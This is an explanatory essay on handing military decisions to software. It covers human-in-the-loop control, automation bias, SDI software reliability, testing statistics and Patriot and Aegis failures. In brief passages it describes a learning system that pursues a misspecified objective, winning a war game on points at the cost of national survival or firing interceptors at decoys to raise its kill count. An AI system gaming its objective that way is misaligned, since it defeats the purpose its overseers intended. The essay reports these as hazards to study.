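# Human judgement in military decisions handed to machines, and the trust this places in programmers

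## How military decisions pass from commanders to programmers

Armed forces use software to detect threats, to recommend targets and, in some weapons, to fire. Singer (2009), in *In the Loop?*, traces the practice to the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated when an American B-17 should drop its bombs. Since the 1980s American warships have carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks and engages aircraft and missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups Aegis with Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, and Phalanx, a ship's gun for last-moment defence. Under defined conditions, all three can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

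An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. A *decision-support system* finds, ranks or recommends options, such as targets, and leaves the formal decision to a person. With either one, it can be hard to say who exercised judgement over a use of force, and when. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, which holds that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation" and that it takes awareness of the particular situation and the creative ability to find a practical answer.

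Fast weapons, and machines that react to them, shorten the time a force has to answer a threat. A person needs some minimum time to notice the threat, understand it and weigh a response. With less time than that, the person can only approve the machine's proposal without checking it or let the machine act alone. The commander then relies on the people who wrote the rules, picked the data and set the thresholds months or years earlier, for a whole class of situations. "Programmers" is a convenient name for all these people, though some of them train a system or tune its settings and never write code.

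Even in a slow war, officers can run short of time if they have enough decisions to make. An officer who receives 100 recommendations an hour has 36 seconds for each. Singer reports that operators performed about 50 per cent worse on average when they controlled two drones at once instead of one, and that the US Army nevertheless planned to have two soldiers supervise ten ground robots.

### An invented system with 20 seconds to react

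In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a missile battery protects an air base. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second appears 5 kilometres away, so it will arrive in 20 seconds. The radar and its software need 5 seconds to establish a track and label it. The interceptor flies at 500 metres a second, so to hit the missile one kilometre from the base, it must launch within 14 seconds of the missile's appearance. That gives the operator nine seconds to decide whether to fire. If the designers want time for a second shot in case the first one misses, they reserve another five seconds, which leaves the operator four.

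Before the missile appeared, the programmers had already decided:

- which combinations of speed, height and heading count as a threat;
- which recordings of missiles and aircraft the software learned from, and whether these included small civilian planes;
- how high the software's score must be before the word "hostile" appears on the screen;
- how to treat an aircraft that sends no identification signal;
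- which of two simultaneous threats to engage first;
- what the screen shows, and what it leaves out;
- whether the battery fires or holds if the operator does nothing.

The operator still chooses the mode at the start of the watch, within the commander's orders, and then has four seconds to say yes or no. His judgement can help because he may know something no sensor can detect, such as that a friendly aircraft with a broken radio is due back at about this time. But he has to remember this and act on it within the four seconds.

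The score in the third item affects both false warnings and missed missiles. If 5,000 harmless aircraft cross the area in a month and the software mislabels one in a thousand, the operator sees five false warnings that month. A stricter score that mislabels one in ten thousand cuts this to one every two months, but leaves more real missiles unlabelled. Engineering can describe this trade-off but cannot determine how many wrong shots to accept to avoid missing one missile. Most commanders would think that decision is theirs, but a programmer may have made it by leaving a default value in place.

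Commanders can take back some of these decisions from programmers. Singer describes an Aegis mode in which the crew sets priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to apply them. The commander then decides more of the policy, but must still do so in advance and in the terms the software offers.

### The loop

Officials usually answer the concern by promising to keep a human in "the loop", a loose term for a decision-making process (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). A 2015 statement by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the usual distinctions. With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot use force until a person approves that action. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The human is "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene. In the invented battery,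 a human in the loop has a consent button and a human on the loop has a stop button, so an operator who freezes lets the missile in under the first arrangement and lets the battery fire under the second. American Security Project cites Phalanx in its autonomous mode as a real case of a human on the loop.

When an operator has four seconds to act, these arrangements differ mainly in what happens if the operator does nothing, though they look like very different degrees of control on an organisation chart. The programmers chose that default too. Singer looked at accidents with air-defence systems and concluded that the human role had amounted to a veto, which crews were unwilling to use against a computer they thought was quicker and better than they were.

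Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it *automation bias*. For example, an operator at an air-defence battery might consent to fire on an aircraft that the screen labels "hostile", even though the flight schedule shows a cargo plane due at that minute. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. An operator who saw a false warning last week might hold fire on a real missile. Experimenters have measured both tendencies, and which one prevails appears to depend on the task and the person.

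### Too fast to follow, or too opaque to judge

Discussions of military AI often fail to distinguish two complaints about machines. One is that they act too fast for a person to follow. The other is that a person cannot judge their advice, either because nobody can trace how they reached it or because they outperform people at the task. A simple test is to imagine giving the operator an hour to check the machine's answer. The problem is speed if a competent person could check it in that time, and opacity if the extra time would not help.

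A gun with three written rules about speed, height and heading acts too fast for anyone to supervise, but anyone can read the rules the week before and object to them. A program that ranks targets overnight leaves plenty of time for review, but people may still be unable to tell why it ranked them as it did, particularly if it is a *neural network*, whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data rather than rules written by hand. A machine that is too fast to supervise therefore requires careful thinking in advance, while one whose reasoning people cannot follow has to be checked using other evidence, such as its record on cases where the right answer is known, or a separate look at the target by someone who has not seen the recommendation.

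Human oversight is harder when a system is highly capable. If the system is right more often than its operator, overruling it on a hunch will usually make the decision worse. The operator is therefore sensible to defer by habit, but will then also approve the system's rare serious errors.

Norbert Wiener made both complaints in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He warned that because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified." By the time a driver reacts, for example, the car may already have hit the wall. A stop button does not solve this by itself, because the person in charge may not learn in time that the machine should be stopped. Wiener compared this person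 to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they send back no sense of the body's position.

Wiener's evidence that such machines are opaque was a program that played checkers (draughts). It adjusted its strategy using the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training it could beat its programmer. Wiener wrote that this kind of automation tends to remove "from the mind of the designer and operator an effective understanding" of how the machine reaches its conclusions. The inclusion of the designer is troubling because the argument that judgement has moved to the programmers assumes that they know what they decided. If the machine learns, they may know only what they gave it to learn from and how it scored.

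Wiener allowed that people might understand any machine "sooner or later", but perhaps long after it had finished its task. The problem of understanding machines therefore overlaps with the problem of their speed, because understanding also takes time. However, engineers can spend months studying a system before it enters service, while nobody can extend the time available to respond to a missile attack.

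Applying this to war, he thought learning machines might one day program the pushing of the button in a nuclear exchange. They could not learn from experience, because enough nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. They would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. If a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to interfere, its users need to be sure they have given it the purpose they actually want. The programmers of the invented battery could make the same mistake. If they reward it for the number of objects it destroys, it may fire every interceptor at cheap decoys.

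Four decades later Thomas K. Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, turned the worry into a forecast in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), published in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. In the passages that Singer quotes, Adams expected weapons to become "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct, and the human role to shrink to that of a supervisor who steps in when the system malfunctions. This is mostly the speed problem, with the number of weapons added. An *Aviation Week* report of the time, which I. M. Esperto (2001) reposted on a pilots' forum, includes his remark that the difference between machines that help with attack decisions and machines that make them "is a matter of programming". In the battery, that difference could be a single setting that determines what happens when the operator does nothing.

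Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, considers reports of human obsolescence exaggerated and points out that analysts in the 1960s also expected human performance to count for much less in combat.

### The case for delegation

Adams did not welcome what he predicted, but others do, and their case is strongest where an attack leaves no time for deliberation. Insisting on a considered human decision in the battery's four seconds means, in practice, accepting that some missiles will get through. Singer reports that C-RAM, an American system for shooting down rockets and mortar rounds, already fired without human command in Iraq and Afghanistan. A remote operator also needs a radio link, and the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argues for a ban but explains why doing without a link appeals to militaries. An enemy can jam or capture the link, which may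 also give away the weapon's position and always adds delay.

Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), an opinion article, argues that war is becoming too fast for human brains and that countries which insist on human approval risk losing. It also argues that people in combat are hasty and prone to panic and rage, and gives the example of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, an airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014 by a missile system under full human control. The article claims that a modern autonomous system could have recognised a civilian aircraft in 50 milliseconds by querying its identification signal. It cites no test for that figure, and the system would have held fire only if its programmers had told it to make the query and act on the answer. Even so, any fair comparison of human and machine judgement has to count human failures like this one.

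The article's best argument is that a programmer who writes a firing rule makes a genuine choice, with time to reflect and consult, and the machine merely carries it out. On this view, delegation improves judgement because the decision is made calmly in an office instead of by a frightened operator. The argument has considerable merit, since a lawyer, a pilot and an engineer who argue for a month over how to treat silent aircraft will probably write a better rule than anyone could devise in four seconds.

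But programmers decide without seeing the case, so their rule covers the situations they imagined, which may not include the one the operator faces. The argument is also weaker for learned systems, as the article concedes when it calls trainers who cannot explain their system's decisions reckless and negligent. And the need for speed justifies less than those who cite it often want it to. A missile in flight has to be stopped before it hits, but an attack on a building has no such built-in deadline. If officers have only seconds to approve one, that is because a commander or a planner chose that pace.

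Singer describes how exceptions made for good reasons accumulate. Robot makers had built machines that automatically point a laser at whoever fires on them, and an American officer remarked that such a machine could also shoot that person. Formal approval can remain in place through all these exceptions and hide how little judgement is left behind it. The log records that a person pressed the button, but not whether that person could have had a reason not to. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and pressing a button does not by itself meet that standard.

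### Checking the choices before the system is used

Critics and defenders of delegating military decisions to machines both place the important decision before the battle. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes human authority moving "upstream", into design and authorisation, as autonomy grows, while responsibility is spread thinly among everyone who handled the system. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in a report summarised in Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) that designers must build in safeguards from the start, because by the time a choice reaches the operator it is probably too late. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants certification before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress can examine the design choices and learn where a system is most likely to fail.

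A system's *specification* is the written statement of what it must and must not do. *Verification* is checking that the system meets its specification. If the battery's specification says that it must never fire at an object moving slower than 100 metres a second, testers can feed it thousands of slow tracks and see whether it ever fires. For some programs they can also use *formal verification*, which proves mathematically that the property holds for every input in a stated range.

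*Validation* is checking that a system that meets its specification also does what its users need in the real setting. The battery could follow its speed rule and still be dangerous, because a small passenger aircraft approaching a nearby airfield may fly faster than 100 metres a second. No proof about the program would reveal this. Somebody has to notice that the rule is wrong, which takes more knowledge of airfields than of code.

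In *operational testing*, the intended users operate the system under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Ordinary soldiers would run the battery at night, tired, with radios failing and drones imitating missiles, and the testers would see whether anyone uses those four seconds. Such trials can also expose *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used, such as when a classifier trained over desert is used over a crowded coast. The trials cannot reproduce a real enemy, who will study the battery and attack in ways the testers did not try.

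## Missile-defence software that could not be tested in war: the Strategic Defense Initiative and Golden Dome

Engineers can learn from imitating a cruise missile or a swarm of drones on a test range, but they cannot imitate thousands of nuclear warheads arriving within half an hour. A defence against such an attack would therefore face its first realistic trial in war. American scientists argued about this in public after March 1983, when President Reagan asked them to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied satellites and ground-based rockets that would destroy Soviet missiles and warheads in flight.

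The Strategic Defense Initiative's software would have had to detect the launches, calculate where the missiles were heading, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target, aim it, and work out which shots had missed. Engineers called this battle management. The officers on duty would have had minutes at most to correct a mistake.

In 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office in charge, asked nine scientists to advise it on computing for battle management. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported that they were to be paid $1,000 a day. David Parnas, a software engineer who had helped to develop the battle computer program of the Navy's A-7 fighter-bomber, attended the first meeting and resigned on 28 June. He published the eight short essays he had sent with his resignation letter as *Software Aspects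 of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He explained that he did not object to weapons research in general and had done much of it himself.

### Parnas's argument

Most things that engineers build respond smoothly to small changes. A slightly heavier load bends a bridge slightly more, so an engineer who has tested the bridge with 10 tonnes and with 20 can predict a good deal about how it will behave with 15. Parnas pointed out that software lacks this property. If a missile battery must never fire at anything slower than 100 metres a second, it will treat tracks at 99.9 and 100.1 in opposite ways, and a test of one reveals nothing about the other. Small errors can therefore have large effects, as when a slight clock error in 1991 led a Patriot battery to look for a Scud missile in the wrong place.

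Testers could make up for this if they could try every case. Early digital equipment had few enough states to allow it, and computer hardware repeats the same small circuits many times, so engineers can test one of them exhaustively. Large programs are too varied for either approach. A program with only 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10^15 combinations of them, and a computer that tried a million every second would need about 36 years to try them all.

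People nevertheless rely on software every day. Parnas argues that they can because programming is a craft of trial and error, in which programmers expect the first version to be wrong and correct it as testers and users find faults. He objects that the missile shield would deprive programmers of almost everything that makes this process work.

Programmers for the Strategic Defense Initiative would not know the characteristics of their targets. Anyone who writes software to aim a weapon has to make assumptions about the enemy's missiles to decide how often to sample the sensors, what noise to filter out and what a warhead looks like. The Soviet Union could change some of its missiles' characteristics on the day of the attack, and its decoys would be unfamiliar too.

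The programmers would also not know which of their own equipment would still work, because the attacker would destroy or jam part of it. Engineers can build programs that keep working when components fail, but Parnas had seen this succeed only when past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. A nuclear attack would meet none of these conditions. The computing load would also depend on how many missiles and decoys the enemy launched, so the programmers could not plan for a worst case and guarantee that every calculation would finish in time.

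The shield's software also could not be tested in conditions close to battle. Engineers test even a minor change to a military aircraft's software on the ground and then in flights that simulate combat, and faults still turn up in war. Nor could anyone repair the shield's program during an attack that might last 30 minutes. In other wars, programmers had time to fix faults. The Navy flew them out to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

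Parnas also considered techniques that might rescue the project. Better programming methods help, but they depend on experience with similar systems, and there were none. He knew this from a Navy project, begun in 1977, to rewrite an existing program using the best academic methods. Its managers expected it to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. Most artificial intelligence programs at the time copied human experts' rules of thumb, but no expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Formal verification had worked on programs of fewer than 500 lines, and nobody knew enough about the attack to write a specification worth proving a program against.

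He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". Elsewhere he made the stronger claim that the software could not be built at all. The essays support the first claim better, since a program that nobody can test might still happen to work. That claim is damaging enough for most purposes, because a president who cannot find out whether the shield works cannot count on it in a crisis.

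### A looser design and a lower standard

Commander James Offutt, the SDIO's deputy director for battle management, conceded to Mohr that it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable. But he said the research was meant to find better ones and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

The panel carried on without Parnas and reported in December 1985 as the Eastport Study Group. Its *Summer Study 1985* agreed with him more than an official reply might be expected to. The group accepted that software was running up against "inflexible limits" of complexity and reliability, and that a full-scale test was impossible short of war. It was scathing about the contractors, who had designed the satellites and weapons first and treated battle management as an extra worth less than five per cent of the cost.

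The panel proposed redesigning the shield to make its software manageable. The satellites would form loose battle groups, each tracking and shooting at what it could detect, while a central command kept overall authority. Uncoordinated groups would sometimes fire at the same missile, but the panel found that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 per cent in such cases. With the looser design, the programs would be simpler, the failure of one group would not bring down the rest, and engineers could test a small part of the shield and infer how the whole would perform.

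The panel's model for this inference was the American nuclear missile force, which nobody had tested in full either. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to hit in a war, because a fault in one does not cause a fault in the next. (Twenty trials are not many. At 95 per cent confidence, 16 hits are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent.)

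This is a good answer to Parnas's worries about size and the loss of equipment, but it does much less about unknown targets. If every battle group runs the same program, they all rely on the same assumptions about what a warhead looks like, even on separate hardware, and a decoy that works against one will work against them all. The panel itself gave diversity as a reason for confidence in the nuclear force, since a Soviet countermeasure against one weapon would leave the others intact. To claim the same for the shield, the SDIO would have needed several teams to write different software from different assumptions, at several times the cost.

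Supporters of SDI also denied that the shield had to be nearly perfect. A Cold War paper published by the Nautilus Institute (2012) gives their arithmetic. If each layer stops 80 per cent of what reaches it, three layers let through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, and four let through 0.16 per cent. This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If there were a one in ten chance that an error in shared tracking software disabled every layer, there would be a one in ten chance that the shield stopped no warheads, however many layers it had, even though it would otherwise stop over 99 per cent of them.

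By 1988 the official aims were lower still. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study by Congress's technical advisers, noted that the SDIO had never adopted the goal of a leakproof shield. The first version might stop "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of Soviet warheads. Its purpose was to make Soviet planners unsure which targets they would destroy, and so less inclined to attack.

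A tactic called adaptive preferential defence could make even a weak missile defence useful. In the study's example, 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 targets. Half the targets face one warhead each, and the other half face three each. The defender has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If he assigns them at random, about 312 targets survive. If he first protects the 500 targets that face a single warhead, the remaining 500 interceptors can save 166 of the others, for a total of 666. But this doubling depends on software that can work out where every warhead is going and distinguish it from a decoy. It also requires the kind of coordination that the Eastport panel had wanted to reduce.

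The complaint that no large program is free of errors does not rule out a shield built to the lower standard, since a shield that has to stop one warhead in five can tolerate many small errors. Large errors could still make it fail. The Office of Technology Assessment saw a significant probability that the software would "suffer a catastrophic failure" in its first real war, which it defined as a loss of 90 per cent or more of performance. A shield built to stop 20 per cent of the warheads would then stop two per cent or fewer.

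An untestable shield might still deter an attack, because neither Soviet nor American planners could be sure whether its software would work. That is probably the best argument for such a shield, but it applies only before a war, and only while the other side thinks the shield might work. Lin (1985), in *Software for ballistic missile defense*, was one of the critics who pressed the question of what the shield was for. Cohen and Seitz (1986), in *Star Wars Software*, defended the Eastport report and replied to his concern about deterrence that the panel had no charter to propose national policy. That is a fair reply, but the shield's purpose determines how reliable the software has to be, so the engineers could hardly ignore it.

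Herbert Lin, then a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had titled an earlier draft of his analysis "Military software and BMD: an insoluble problem?" (BMD is ballistic-missile defence). His Scientific American article for general readers, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, said only that reliable software for such a shield "may be impossible". He told reporters that the basic lesson was that "no program works the first time". That claim is easier to test against experience than Parnas's whole argument, and one defender of SDI thought he had a counterexample.

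John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research who had also helped invent methods for proving programs correct, compared the shield's software to that of the telephone network in a letter written a month after Parnas resigned (McCarthy, 1985). The shield was expected to need 6 to 10 million instructions and about 4,500 interconnections. AT&T's switching software had 50 million lines and 14,000 interconnections, and McCarthy said it had worked well from the moment the company turned it on. He added that computers could check proofs for parts of a program, and that simulated battles could be harsher than any real attack.

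The telephone example answers the objection that the software would be too large. It is doubtful evidence about first use, because the Office of Technology Assessment cited the same long-distance network as software that became highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. Even if McCarthy was right about the first day, telephone engineers knew from long experience what callers do, and callers were not trying to bring the network down. Making a simulation harsher does not help if it leaves out the kind of difficulty that a real attack would present. For example, 10,000 simulated decoys of a familiar type might be easier to handle than 50 of a type that nobody had thought of.

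Twenty years later, in a 2005 article in The New Atlantis, the veteran programmer Mark Halpern blamed customers instead. He argued that most programs have faults because buyers will not pay for better ones, and that a government could pay. He called software dependable because it never wears out and always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions. But a program can be dependable in this sense and still mistake a certain warhead for a decoy every time. A government can pay for better verification, but its programmers still will not know what the enemy will launch. Halpern's stronger point was that a small power such as North Korea might have few decoys or none, which makes the problem much easier.

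The SDIO also cited the Minuteman nuclear missile and the Navy's Aegis as precedents. The armed forces had put both into service without complete system tests. The Eastport panel trusted the nuclear force, which included Minuteman, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. The Office of Technology Assessment thought Aegis, like the telephone network, differed too much from a full missile shield to serve as a model.

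### What a faultless record proves

All these replies assume that some amount of testing would be enough. Statisticians can calculate that amount, at least in the simplest case, where a system has passed every trial so far.

Let p be the unknown probability that the system fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high value of p would make such a run unlikely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value at which a faultless run has only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

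(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, this comes to about 3/n once n is more than a few dozen.

| Faultless trials | Upper bound on failure probability | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After 20 perfect interceptions, the true failure rate could still be about one in seven. To show that it is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If a trial fails, they need more, and if they repair the fault, they have a new program and should start counting again.

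For systems that run continuously, engineers set a limit on failures per hour. A common target for an airliner's most critical functions is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 10^-9 an hour. By the same reasoning, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this target. That is some 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running side by side.

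Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practicable amount of testing can establish failure rates this low. They also considered a popular remedy, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the computer chooses among their outputs by vote. This works only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do so at such low rates would again take an impossible amount of testing. The SDIO would have faced the same difficulty if it had tried to diversify its battle groups.

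Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how much confidence a faultless record justifies. For someone who starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system that has run for t hours without failing will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. Other evidence, such as a very simple design or a long record with a similar product, can justify more confidence than the testing alone.

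Testing a missile shield looks possible by these standards, because the shield has to work for half an hour rather than a billion hours. Three thousand simulated attacks of 30 minutes each take 1,500 hours, or about two months on one simulator. Offutt and McCarthy were right that a computer could run enough trials. But the formula holds only if the trials are a fair sample of what the system will face in use and the program does not change.

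Suppose that the simulator covers nine-tenths of the situations that could arise in war and leaves out the rest because nobody thought of them. After 3,000 faultless runs, the bound for the familiar situations is 0.1 per cent. The runs did not test the others, so the failure probability there could be 100 per cent. The bound for the war as a whole is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 100, or about 10 per cent, and a million more runs would not lower it much. Real programs have failed in this way under quite mild changes of circumstance. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* describes how the computers of six F-22 fighters crashed in 2007 as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first flight from Hawaii to Japan.

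Trials are an even weaker guide to performance in war because the enemy chooses how to attack. If the shield fails against one attack plan in 10,000, a test of 3,000 plans picked at random has only about a 26 per cent chance of including a bad one. An adversary who finds such a plan, by spying or by studying the published tests, will use it every time, and the shield will fail every time. It is worth employing people to attack the system as cleverly as they can, but the result then depends on their ingenuity rather than on the number of trials.

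Updates raise a more awkward problem, since both sides of the SDI dispute wanted them. The Eastport panel called for a system that could evolve continuously while in service, to keep up with new technology and new threats. Yet each change produces an untested program, and earlier test results apply only to the extent that engineers can show the change doesn't affect the rest of the software. Frequent updates therefore help a defender keep up with the enemy but sacrifice much of the test record, while infrequent updates preserve a good record against older missiles.

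### Golden Dome

The United States is again planning to put interceptors in orbit, as part of President Trump's Golden Dome missile-defence programme. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May 2026 that the programme "has an autonomous element to it", The Cipher Brief reported. He described a space-based interceptor that could "hopefully" hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it releases decoys and several warheads. He gave this as one reason why the department's directive on autonomous weapons needs updating.

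Space-based missile defence needs autonomy because any delay shrinks the area each satellite can protect. Suppose, in round numbers, that sensors take 30 seconds to detect and confirm a launch, leaving 60 seconds for an interceptor that travels at 5 kilometres a second. The interceptor can reach a missile 300 kilometres away. If the satellites carrying the interceptors are spread evenly over the Earth, only about one in 1,800 is that close to any given launch site. An officer who takes ten seconds to decide cuts the reach to 250 kilometres, and the country needs 44 per cent more satellites for the same protection. A 30-second decision halves the reach and quadruples the number of satellites. Planners can therefore calculate what it would cost to allow time for human judgement, and hardly any government would pay for four times as many satellites.

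Hitting missiles early also partly answers Parnas, because the software does not have to pick out warheads among decoys that the missile has not yet released. But it has less time to judge whether the rising rocket is an attack, a test or a satellite launch. The Eastport panel had suggested that a purely defensive force might need less human control than an offensive one, and noted that its space weapons could do no damage on the ground, which would limit the harm if the software shot by mistake. But the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that most such weapons can also destroy satellites, and a country that lost a rocket or a satellite to an American interceptor might not accept that the act was defensive. An adversary can also reduce the time available by building missiles that burn out sooner, as both studies of the 1980s expected the Soviet Union to do.

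Michael told the senators that there would be several demonstrations, and that the primary one, which is to include laser weapons, would take place in the summer of 2028. A demonstration can show that a design is physically possible, which matters for a project that many engineers doubt. It provides only weak evidence of reliability, because it is a single trial against a missile that the Americans launch themselves at a time they know, and one success is compatible with a failure probability of up to 95 per cent.

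Parnas's premises have not all held up equally well. His objection about the size of the program is weaker now, because engineers run far larger programs than those of 1985 and faster computers make it easier to meet deadlines. Even so, Arms Control Wonk (2005) cited a case study that still called missile defence "the most challenging real-world software engineering problem imaginable". A realistic full test is still impossible, at least for a large attack, though engineers can come much closer to one for an attack of one or two missiles from a small power. His premise that there would be no time for repairs is stronger than it was, because 90 seconds is a twentieth of the half-hour he thought too short.

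Modern programmers would also still lack knowledge of the enemy's weapons. Instead of asking experts for rules, as programmers did in the 1980s, they would train a neural network to find the distinguishing features in recordings of launches. This removes Parnas's difficulty that no expert knows the rules. But the network still needs recordings of the missiles and decoys it will face, and the United States can record only those that other countries choose to launch within sight of its sensors.

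## Patriot and Aegis: air-defence failures in 1988, 1991 and 2003

The Strategic Defense Initiative never faced a real attack, but Patriot and Aegis have both been used in combat, and official investigators have reconstructed three of their failures in detail. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser shot down an airliner that the ship's computers had tracked correctly. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an incoming missile because of an arithmetic error in its program. In 2003 Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft after their software falsely detected missiles.

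### Dhahran: the clock error

On 25 February 1991, late in the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. A congressional subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, to find out why. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

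When Patriot's radar picks up something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. It then examines only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system treats it as a confirmed Scud and can fire.

Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the program had to convert the count into seconds. Computers store fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and no finite sum of these equals one tenth, just as no finite decimal equals one third. The computer, a 1970s design, had only 24 bits for each number. If one bit holds the sign, 23 remain for the fraction, and cutting off the digits that don't fit turns one tenth into 838,860/8,388,608, which is too small by about 0.000000095.

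There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, so by then the clock is wrong by

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

A Scud covers several hundred metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would move from its proper place:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
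| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the last distance would be about 575 metres. Either distance is far too large for the system to track a Scud. Tracking fails once the range gate has shifted by 50 per cent, which happens after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

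The same error would hardly have mattered in the war Patriot was designed for. The Army had expected to use it in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles an hour, and to move each battery every few hours to hide it. After eight hours, the range gate for a target at that speed would be off by about 18 metres. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in one place for days and faced targets more than twice as fast. This was a distribution shift, though none of the program was learned from data.

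The Army had evidence of the fault two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared it would shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, a simple multiplication would have shown that the system stopped working after 20 hours. Officials did not do this calculation because they assumed other crews never ran their batteries for eight hours.

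They corrected the program and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The battery had run for just over 100 hours, so its crew must have last restarted it on about 21 February, the day of the warning. If the warning had included an instruction for crews to restart every eight hours, the battery could have tracked the Scud, though its missiles might still have missed.

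The soldiers at Dhahran were trusting code that no operator could be expected to check, and more tests of the usual length would not have revealed the fault. The range gate was only seven metres off after an hour, so the system would have passed 1,000 one-hour trials, and the 3/n rule would then have put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent. A single day-long trial would have revealed the fault, but the Army ran an endurance test only after the war. Formal verification could also have found the error, but only if the specification had stated how long the clock had to stay accurate.

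### Iraq: the classification rules

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot did well at intercepting ballistic missiles, which it had failed to do at Dhahran. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. At least eight of these engagements succeeded, and the missiles did no damage. But Patriot units also killed three allied airmen.

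In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. Patriot units had no orders to shoot at aircraft, but they could fire at such a missile in self-defence. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic identification query, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

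The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British board of inquiry's finding that the Tornado's flight met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The program seems to have met its specification, so verification would have found nothing wrong. The failure was in validation, because the specification did not suit conditions over Kuwait.

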